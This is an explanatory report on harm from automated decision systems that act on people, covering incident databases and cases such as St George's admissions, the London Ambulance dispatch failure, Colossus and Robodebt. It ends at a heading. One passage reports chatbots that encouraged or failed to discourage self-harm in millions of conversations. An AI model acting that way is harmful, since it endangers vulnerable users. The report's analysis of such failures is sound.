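# Harm from automated systems with agency over people: the record since the 1980s and the incentives behind it

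## What it means to give a system agency over people

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions about people. Since the 1980s, organisations have used such systems to choose candidates for interview, calculate debts, allocate care and dispatch ambulances, and more recently to brake cars. The methods have changed from rules that programmers wrote one at a time to models that learn from data and write fluent text. People have come to harm throughout this period. Harm here means damage to body or mind, or a serious loss of money, liberty, livelihood or care.

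A system has agency over people if its output has consequences for a person even when no human does anything further. This test largely shows how much authority an organisation has given a program. Most software that handles information about people, such as a spreadsheet of tenants, does nothing to them by itself.

### Applying the test

Suppose a benefits officer works out an overpayment on a pocket calculator. Even if the figure is wrong, nobody owes anything unless the officer acts on it.

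A risk score on a caseworker's screen may rank a claimant as a likely fraudster, but somebody still has to open an investigation or stop a payment. The software gives advice, perhaps bad advice, which affects the claimant only through what the caseworker does next.

An automatic debt letter differs from the score, although the program behind it may be simpler. The program compares two sets of records, calculates a debt and sends a demand with a deadline. If nobody in the department does anything, the recipient owes the money when the deadline passes, which makes this a decision by default. Staff can cancel the debt, but someone has to notice the mistake and make the effort.

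A car's automatic braking system goes further still, by taking direct action. The computer applies the brakes, often before the driver has time to object.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes people "in the loop" from people "on the loop". Someone in the loop takes an active part in the decision, while someone on the loop, such as the driver of a partly automated car, watches a system that is already acting and can take over from it. People are bad at watching passively for long periods. Moving a worker from in the loop to on the loop can be enough to give a system agency over people, even if the software stays the same.

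The test also covers withholding something a person would otherwise have received. If a program halves a disabled person's care hours, and the cut takes effect unless someone objects, the program has done something to that person.

Suppose an official must sign every recommendation, has forty seconds for each, and signs them all. Under a literal reading of the test, this system has no agency over people, because nothing happens without a signature. That would be a silly result, so the definition also covers systems for which human approval is only a formality. This addition is vaguer than the test, and an organisation can always point to the signature as evidence that a person decided. Trained professionals can end up in nearly the same position as the official. Hoffmann describes doctors who, fearing for their licences, rely heavily on an opioid risk score that its vendor presents as advice.

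*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents, said that systems that only output recommendations typically have limited potential for harm, and that the greater danger lies in direct control, where people cannot necessarily correct a mistake. That seems right as a tendency, but it assumes that whoever reads the recommendation is free to ignore it.

### Consciousness, accuracy and sophistication

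A system can have agency in this sense without having a mind. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) sets aside consciousness and moral agency. It also argues that calling a system agentic does not absolve the people who built or deployed it, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the human choices behind the machine. Chan and colleagues share that concern, but conclude that people who rule out machine agency in principle will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency.

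Whether a system has agency over people also doesn't depend on its accuracy. A debt program that got every sum right would still have agency over the people it billed, and a broken calculator has none. Accuracy affects how often a system with agency harms people.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. Her evidence is a series of cases in which single-purpose systems did serious damage. These cases show that a system can hurt people without being sophisticated, but she did not measure the correlation, so they don't establish how weak it is.

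Chan and colleagues prefer a scale to a yes-or-no test. They name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
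- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system does all of this itself when given only the topic.

The yes-or-no test considers only one characteristic, directness of impact. The debt letter therefore passes easily, even though it scores close to zero on underspecification because programmers wrote every step. Chan and colleagues study systems that find their own methods in open-ended settings, and they treat older automated decision-making as closely related. Directness is still the characteristic to use for a record of injuries, because it determines whether anyone has a chance to catch a mistake before it affects someone.

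### The types of system

An expert system applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to judge a particular case. Businesses widely adopted these programs in the 1980s. XCON, one of the best known, had authority over computer parts but not people. It selected components for customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986.

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of an event such as fraud or injury. American courts have used such scores in bail and sentencing decisions. A score gains agency when it triggers an action automatically, or when the person reading it cannot in practice override it.

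A generative model learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images or other content on request. The test is hard to apply to chatbots, the most familiar form, because their words reach the user with no human in between, but the effect depends on how the user responds to them.

An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions without approval for each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement of research aims, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Outsiders have little information with which to judge these products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information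 for 135 of 240 safety entries.

Much of the software that has injured people was ordinary software that did fixed arithmetic, matched records or controlled equipment, and it belongs to none of these types. This report includes such software whenever it held the same kind of authority over a person, and labels each case as ordinary software so that nobody mistakes it for AI. A rule that admitted only AI would also be hard to apply. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures. Incident number 3 in that database was the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an aircraft whose flight-control software few engineers would call AI.

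### The argument

Injuries could be bad luck, or the teething troubles of each new technology. The argument that they come from something more persistent concerns the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use on people (the developer builds it, and one organisation may do both). It goes like this:

1. Systems with agency over people have injured people.
2. Adequate supervision costs money, and deployers save that money by removing it.
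3. Much of the harm falls on others.
4. Deployers neglect the risk: they fail to look for it, underrate it, or go ahead despite a clear warning.

Therefore supervision falls short and injuries recur.

Adequate supervision means review by people who have the information, time, skill and power to reverse the system's decisions, and who suffer no penalty for doing so.

Premises 3 and 4 do separate work, and either could carry the conclusion without the other. Some invented figures make this easier to see. Say that an unsupervised system has a 1 per cent chance, in each case it handles, of causing a loss of £100,000, and that a proper review costs £300 and would prevent the loss. The expected harm is £1,000 per case, so the review is well worth having. But if the deployer would pay only a fifth of any loss, its own expected cost is £200, and a perfectly well-informed deployer skips the review.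 Now let the deployer pay for everything, but believe that the chance is a quarter of 1 per cent. Its expected cost looks like £250, and it skips the review again. In general, a deployer that cares only about its own costs pays for review when

believed chance of loss × size of loss × share it pays > cost of review.

A deployer that misjudges the odds of harm needs a different remedy from one that knows the odds and leaves others to pay. Making the first pay for the harm does not fix the problem, and neither does giving the second better information.

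Chan and colleagues give a simple rationale for premise 2. A less agentic system by definition needs more human intervention, so a more agentic one might do the same task much more cheaply. This is a reason to expect companies to cut supervision, but evidence of whether they did has to come from the cases. For premise 4, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier organisational disasters, lists concealed information, discouraged dissent and sidelined research on harms. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier performs.)

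The argument has weaknesses. Lawsuits and bad press may cost enough to make deployers careful, which would weaken premise 3. The harm may come from a harsh policy, whether a clerk or a computer applies it. And the conclusion that injuries recur could be true even if they are rarer than when people did the work.

### What the evidence is

The strongest evidence comes from official inquiries and court judgments. An inquiry with legal powers can demand internal documents and question the people who made the decisions, and in court each side can challenge the other's account. Litigation sometimes uncovers errors that the organizations involved had missed. In Arkansas, Hoffmann notes, neither the state agency nor the vendor detected the errors in a home-care algorithm until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. But courts rule only on the questions the parties bring, many cases settle without any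 finding, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations. Governments tend to order inquiries into disasters and leave smaller failures unexamined.

Incident databases cover far more cases in far less depth. McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where expert investigators examine the technical and human factors in an accident before their report goes into a shared archive. The database had no such investigators and relies on documents from the popular, trade and academic press. Its editors accept alleged harms and near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents, compared with 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which uses language models to sort news stories. The OECD's figure includes duplicates, partly because articles about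 the same event that appear more than four days apart can count as separate incidents.

Companies contribute very little to these incident databases, which hold only what someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to filings with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent. Half of the matched incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. That fits premises 3 and 4 but doesn't show which explains the omissions. A company may leave out a risk because it expects to face no consequences for it, or because it never looked for it.

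Hoffmann used the AI Incident Database to study how AI harm occurs. CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 incidents, tracing the "chain of harm" from deployment to outcome in each and requiring a direct link between the system's behaviour and the damage. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from the patterns in those chains. Three involve intent: harm by design, misuse of a system against its developer's wishes, and attacks on a system. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (errors, malfunctions, bias), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. For example, a scheduling program can save a shop money but leave its staff with unpredictable wages.

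CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half. Hoffmann therefore drew a random sample of 200 incidents and sorted them by mechanism, and an incident could have more than one. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, appearing in 89 incidents. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one.

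The figure of 89 describes the database and is only a loose guide to harm outside it, because attention-grabbing incidents are overrepresented and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is undercounted. The line between intended and unintended harm is also less clear than the six categories suggest. Hoffmann could not see internal decisions, so she counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This makes the data less useful for premise 4, because a deployer that recklessly ignored a foreseeable harm can be put in the same category as one that could not have known about it.

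In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen surveyed only deaths and near-deaths. He searched the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection for words such as "fatal" and "suicide", added incidents that the OECD monitor had graded as deaths, and sorted the results into five categories. Robots were the largest category, with over 50 incidents, well over 30 of them crashes of autonomous or partly autonomous vehicles. The other four were essential services (including policing, welfare and care-home staffing), hazardous guidance (such as bad navigation directions), algorithmic recommendations, and conversational agents.

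Tuovinen cautions that the figure for robots is misleading. Industrial robots typically run on conventional programs, surgeons steer surgical robots by remote control, and in many of the Tesla crashes it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. A surgical robot that moves only when the surgeon moves it does not meet the test of agency. One person did all the sorting, and Tuovinen calls the findings tentative. The findings are also dated, because the searches were run in spring 2025. They turned up two suicides with a suspected link to a chatbot, whereas Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database for 2025 alone.

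### Why the counts give no rate of harm

More incidents need not mean more dangerous systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use and the chance that anyone reports it. Roughly:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database.

Usually only the left-hand side is available.

Mengesha and colleagues' worked example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Using user numbers, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, the researchers estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4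 million. Entries therefore grew sixfold while harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, and the harmful share of conversations fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The estimate depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. A simulation of the researchers' uncertainty gave about 59 per cent of the weight to the reading that use grew while harm per use fell, and 32 per cent to "unclassifiable".

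Reporting also favours some injuries over others. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, recognise the software's part in it, record it and publicise the record. A shocking chatbot message to an English-speaking user easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably does not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same gap, since harms that build up slowly rarely produce an event to report. Harm from wrong debts and reduced care can also build up slowly. The bias changes over time as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention pushes counts up as use grows, while editors lose interest in failures that have become routine.

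The counts also lack a human baseline. Showing that automation made matters worse would require knowing how often clerks, dispatchers and drivers injure people in the same work. AI incident databases don't record human errors, such as a clerk sending a demand to the wrong person. A full analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues say, also has to subtract any harm the system prevented.

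## Admissions, ambulance and insurance software of the 1980s and 1990s

A rule-based program makes a decision from facts that someone enters in a form or that it derives from other entries. Each rule checks for a condition and, if it holds, adds or subtracts points or excludes an option. The program then compares the total with a cut-off or picks the highest-ranked option.

A hypothetical medical school interviews any applicant who scores at least 50 points. One applicant gets 40 points for exam results, 15 for a reference and 5 for playing sport, and is interviewed with a total of 60. If the school also deducted 15 points for some trait this applicant has, the total would fall to 45 and the applicant would be rejected. The deduction changes the outcome only for applicants with the trait who would otherwise have scored from 50 to 64, and they can't detect it from the rejection letter.

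A program like this treats every form the same way, which was much of its appeal. But people still choose which facts to use, how much weight to give each one and where to set the cut-off.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London, helped read its applications and thought a computer could do the job. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the readers rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped a program would be more consistent than his colleagues.

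He studied how the assessors chose applicants and wrote rules to match. Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, *A Blot on the Profession*, reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year both the program and human assessors graded the applicants, and the close match persuaded administrators that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. People still interviewed the applicants it let through, but its rejections were final.

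The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost three points on average.

Some staff at the school had worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review had noticed the program's rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the reviewing committee that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that Franglen turned pale and replied, "It used to be worse". It is unclear whether he meant the human assessors or an earlier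 version of the program.

The Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex. If they had done as well at interview as everyone else, up to about 40 of them would have received an offer. Since the number of places was fixed, other applicants presumably took those places.

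In a written answer recorded in Hansard's *St George's Medical School*, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations of discrimination as proven and had revised its procedures. St George's faced few consequences beyond bad publicity, and the Commission decided against serving it with a formal notice. The school tried to contact people it might have wronged and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

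The program had copied its human selectors, and Lowry and Macpherson stress that it reflected existing bias and added none. They also note that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at the Westminster, another London medical school. There is therefore no evidence that the computer made selection more biased. But it did make the bias harder for staff to see, because many of them did not know what the program contained. The Commission criticised them for not knowing, and criticised those who did know for failing to report it.

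The written rules also made the bias much easier to prove, but IEEE Spectrum's claim that the school was caught only because its bias was in a program seems too strong. Burke and Collier had already published a paper on selection at London medical schools. According to City St George's, in *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, the paper showed clear evidence of racial and sexual discrimination.

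### The London Ambulance Service

The dispatch system that the London Ambulance Service introduced in 1992 was ordinary software. Under the old method, a call taker wrote the details of an emergency on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. An allocator then chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned the station or had a colleague radio the crew.

Managers wanted the computer to do nearly all of this. It would track every vehicle by radio and propose the best one for each incident. If that vehicle was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the vehicle straight away. The call taker formally made the final decision, but was busy answering emergency calls and had little besides the screen to go on. The rules required an allocator's judgement only when no ambulance was that close.

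The service bought the system to improve its response times, which fell far short of national standards. The managers who took over in 1990 saw automation as the main way to do this, and they also hoped it would stop crews and stations from deciding for themselves which vehicle to send.

The London Ambulance Service chose the supplier of its dispatch system under purchasing rules that favoured the lowest bid unless there were "good and sufficient reasons to the contrary", according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The winning consortium bid £937,463, about £700,000 less than its nearest competitor, and included only £35,000 for developing the software. That work went to Systems Options, a small firm that had never built anything similar. The inquiry found no sign in the selection papers that anyone had asked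 why the bid was so low.

In 1990 consultants from Arthur Andersen told the ambulance service's managers to allow £1.5 million and 19 months for a ready-made package, and significantly more of both if they couldn't find one. The service chose to have new software written, but kept the budget at about £1.5 million. Most of the suppliers it met raised concerns about the timetable, and it told them all that the date was not negotiable. It signed the contract in August 1991 and demanded a complete system by 8 January 1992. A fire service that was already a customer of Systems Options warned that the firm was overstretched, but the ambulance service's board never saw the letter.

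Another firm offered to check the software's quality independently during development. The project team didn't reply, because it thought Systems Options could check its own work and that the service should avoid the extra cost. This is direct, small-scale evidence of an organisation going without supervision to save money.

A more expensive supplier might also have failed. Several other bidders said they could meet the deadline, but the inquiry believed that no software company could have delivered a workable system in that time.

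The service missed the January date and brought in the system piece by piece. For months, staff corrected the computer's mistakes using paper records and radio contact. Then, at 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, managers switched to the full design. They removed the paper back-up, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. They also began to run London as one area instead of three, and told staff to use only the allocations the computer proposed. The system still had 81 known faults. By the service's own grading, 44 of them would mean poorer service to patients and two were more serious.

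The inquiry called the reliance on computer allocations "a high risk move". It also found that the computer system worked the same way before and during the breakdown. The change that mattered was in how people worked with it, especially how easily they could correct it. Managers changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of the damage came from the loss of the paper records alone.

The design depended on nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. As calls built up during the day, the errors fed on one another:

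1. Radio blackspots, faulty equipment and missed button presses left the computer with the wrong location or status for some vehicles.
2. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free. This left fewer for the next caller.
3. Each problem produced a message for staff to deal with. Unanswered messages generated more messages, which slowed the computer and pushed older ones off the top of the screen.
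4. People whose ambulance hadn't arrived rang again. The extra calls swamped the call takers, and at the worst point callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer.
5. Frustrated crews became more likely to press the wrong buttons or take a different vehicle from the one assigned, and so the computer's information got worse.

At one point someone cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance on the way.

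The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. The increase in calls came largely from repeat calls. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had also blamed an excessive number of calls, but she later told MPs that this was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence for managers' accusation that crews had deliberately misused the equipment, and concluded that misuse would have been one of many factors at most.

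The computer crashed on 4 November because a programmer had left in some code that used up a little memory each time the system dispatched a vehicle. The back-up failed to take over. The crash caused less disruption than there had been on 26 and 27 October, when the system ran as designed and did not crash. It happened shortly after 2 a.m., when there were few calls, and staff went back to paper.

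No official finding supports the toll of 20 to 30 deaths often given in retellings of the case. At the time, 20 deaths were widely reported, and one union wrote that the computer had "directly led to patients dying". The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry was told that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991, almost a year before the breakdown, and that no court had found the service to blame for a death. The inquiry asked the media to correct their stories.

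The inquiry established that there were long delays in emergency care and a great deal of distress, but not that every patient survived the delays. It reported within four months, and it is often hard to say whether someone would have lived if help had come sooner. The cause was much clearer for the radiation overdoses that the Therac-25 treatment machine gave in the 1980s. The people in charge of the ambulance service faced some of the consequences, as the chief executive resigned and the chairman stepped down.

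### Colossus

After a car accident, an injured person can claim for medical bills and lost wages, which are fairly easy to add up, and for "general damages", mainly pain and suffering, which have no obvious price. Colossus is an expert system that suggests an amount for general damages. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) traces it to 1988, when an Australian government insurer that was losing money asked a software company for a system that would reduce its payouts. American insurers licensed it in the 1990s. Colossus ran on rules that people had written, though *"Colossus" Personal Injury Software* (Harleston, 1999), a briefing for Connecticut's legislature, described it as artificial intelligence.

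The insurer's claims adjuster enters details of the injury and its treatment into the program. It has about 600 injury profiles and 10,000 rules, according to an agreement between state regulators and the large American insurer Allstate, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). The rules convert the entries into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the worst injuries. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range.

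The insurer controls that curve by "tuning" it, which in principle means adjusting it so that the suggestions keep up with recent settlements. Allstate did this every 12 to 18 months in 119 separate regions.

Mark Romano, who had been in charge of tuning at Allstate, describes how an insurer could use the same process to cut payouts. The insurer calculates a "payment rate":

payment rate = actual settlement ÷ top of the range that Colossus suggests.

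At a rate of 1, the top of the range equals what such claims settle for. If the insurer sets the rate at 1.25, the top falls to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent, of that amount. An injury that used to settle for $10,000 now has a suggested maximum of $8,000, and the minimum is usually a fifth below that, at $6,400. If claimants accept these offers, the lower settlements become the data for the next tuning, and the cut would persist even if the insurer matched the curve to them honestly. Insurers can also leave jury awards out of the sample, or have adjusters choose codes for milder injuries.

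Whether Colossus had agency over claimants depended on the insurer. At Allstate, an experienced employee called an evaluation consultant reviewed each file with the adjuster and set the range for negotiation. The company settled over 90 per cent of its Colossus claims within that range, but since a person had set it, this doesn't show that the software was in charge. Other insurers took what their staff called the "hammer" approach and required adjusters to stay within the program's own range. Notes from 1999 that Romano and Hunter quote say that at Ohio Casualty only a manager could waive the system. There, human approval was close to a formality. Claimants could still refuse an offer and sue, if they could afford to wait. (Patients had less room to refuse when insurers later applied algorithms to medical care.)

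Insurers bought Colossus largely to save money. Sellers put the savings at about 20 per cent of claim payments, and one projected that Allstate would save about $308 million. But the savings tended to shrink as adjusters learned which answers would produce the figure they wanted, according to a sales paper from ISO, which sold a rival product. ISO offered a program that recorded repeated attempts and alerted a supervisor. Some of the adjusters it was meant to stop may have been too generous, but others may have been correcting offers that were too low.

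In 2010 Allstate settled with regulators, without admitting fault, after an 18-month examination of its injury claims. It agreed to tune the Colossus program consistently, to tell claimants that it might use the program, and not to reward staff for settling above or below the program's figure. It also paid $10 million, mostly to train state examiners to monitor claims software. None of the money went to claimants.

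The regulators had found poor oversight of tuning but no impropriety in any particular instance of it. James Wrynn, New York's insurance superintendent, said in Claims Journal's *Allstate Settles Claims Software Complaint with States for $10M* that "we found no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims". Examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the examination, interviewed over 40 current and former claims staff and obtained data on nearly two million claims. But they decided not to open individual claim files, so the agreement in the Idaho Department of Insurance order makes no finding about the payment of any particular claim. They could look for patterns in the totals, but they didn't check whether the details entered for an injured person matched that person's medical records.

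Romano and Hunter object to this because they think data entry is where an insurer can most easily hide a reduction. They add that the examiners never contacted Romano, and that the limits on incentives covered adjusters and consultants but not their bosses. They were by then working for the Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group, and much of their report concerns what insurers could do with Colossus rather than what Allstate did. But they quote an internal Allstate memo which states that "Colossus was tuned about 20% less" than its regions had been paying on average. The same memo allowed staff to exceed the program's range. They also report that a class action over Colossus ended with payments of more than $400 million, although a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

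The memo is good evidence that Allstate set out to pay less, but it doesn't prove that the company underpaid claimants, because the earlier settlements might have been too high and pain has no market price to check them against. Comparing a sample of claim files with the medical records and with jury awards for similar injuries would have done much to settle the question.

### Three faults and the checks that would find them

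Testing each program more thoroughly would not have been enough, because the faults were of different kinds. St George's ran a careful test, but the measure of success was how well the program matched the decisions of biased people. Rerunning an application with only the name changed would have exposed the bias in minutes.

The ambulance system's design worked only if its data were almost perfect. A full-load trial of the whole system, with realistic errors in vehicle locations, would probably have revealed this, but the service never ran one.

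Insurers could adjust Colossus's payouts, so the program could pass every technical test while an insurer used low settings to underpay people. To detect this, an outsider has to see how the insurer chose the settings and what its staff entered for real claimants.

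## Systems that accuse people of debt, fraud or theft

Unlike St George's, which unfairly rejected people who applied to it, the organisations in the following cases made demands of people. They used a program's output to claim that someone owed them money, and often that the person had committed fraud or theft.

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. An official who suspects an overpayment looks for evidence and drops the matter if there is none. These systems reversed the burden of proof. The organisations using them treated a difference between two sets of records as a debt, or as fraud, unless the person could explain it in time.

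The difference may have an innocent cause, but a former employer, the organisation itself or its software supplier often holds the records that would show this. Someone who doesn't know how the program calculated its figure also can't tell which records would disprove it.

Suppose a program flags 1,000 people, and 300 of them owe nothing. If 40 per cent of those 300 reply, and every reply succeeds, 120 people clear their names and 180 are left with false debts. In general:

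false findings that stand = people wrongly flagged × share who fail to disprove the finding.

Better software reduces the number of false accusations, but how many wrongly accused people pay depends on factors such as the wording of the letter, the deadline and whether anyone answers the telephone. An organisation can therefore collect more money by making its letters harder to answer, without changing the software.

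### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used ordinary software to match records and do arithmetic. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that it was "not technically an AI system". The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy.

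The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme came about. A long extract from the commission's report appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). For years before the scheme, Human Services had compared benefit claims with tax records only to decide which files to review. Each year its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to report what it had paid and when.

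Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Staff could not have reviewed that many files by hand, and the predicted savings depended on involving them as little as possible.

#### How averaging created debts

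Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only how much an employer had paid them over a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program spread that annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to rebut the inference.

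Take someone who earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the second half on benefit. This person truthfully reports earning nothing in each of those 13 fortnights. The program divides $13,000 by 26 and gets $500 for every fortnight of the year. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150. The supposed overpayment in each fortnight on benefit is then

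(500 − 150) × 0.50 = $175,

and over 13 fortnights it comes to $2,275. The person owes nothing. With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the demand would be for $2,502.50.

Averaging is accurate if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many were also on benefits for only part of the year, like the person in the example. Compliance officers had used averages before, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

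#### Why people could not disprove them

Human Services asked people about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. The extract in barnoldlaw also describes a decision to leave the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

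Replying to the first letter could make things worse. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and total earnings, and many did so because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then average that total and bill them based on the result. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

The department had good evidence that most people wouldn't manage to respond, because only about 40 per cent made contact in its 2015 pilots. The Royal Commission called this alarming in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It meant that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts based on averaging, which would probably be inaccurate. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot. According to its own figures, by late January 2017 it had used averaging to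 raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

#### The checks that disappeared

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this online phase.

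Compliance officers still worked on the scheme, but a long-serving employee told a journalist and the minister's office that staff were not allowed to compare the program's results with evidence a person or employer had already supplied. The minister's department publicly dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect, but it introduced a manual check. The Royal Commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

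Collection was also partly automatic. People on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting money from their payments. The department could also take tax refunds and savings from former recipients. Self Employed Australia's extracts show that a program generated the vast majority of the orders to take this money. People who never saw a letter could first learn of the debt from a missing tax refund or a call from a debt collector.

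#### The legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. A memo to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. But by early March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet contained no such warning. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how the department assessed income would not change.

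At the end of 2016, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of false debts. Social Services then obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case to support this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, saw both the old and new advice, along with an untrue explanation of why they differed. In his April 2017 report, he did not question whether averaging was lawful, and ministers used the report for two years as proof that the scheme was sound.

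Meanwhile, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals were cancelling debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible, but the department that had commissioned the advice never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached much the same conclusion as the lawyers in 2014.

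This is an unusually clear case of going ahead despite a warning, and it also shows that one part of an organisation can hide a risk from another. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence would have been admissible in a criminal trial.

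#### The money and the deaths

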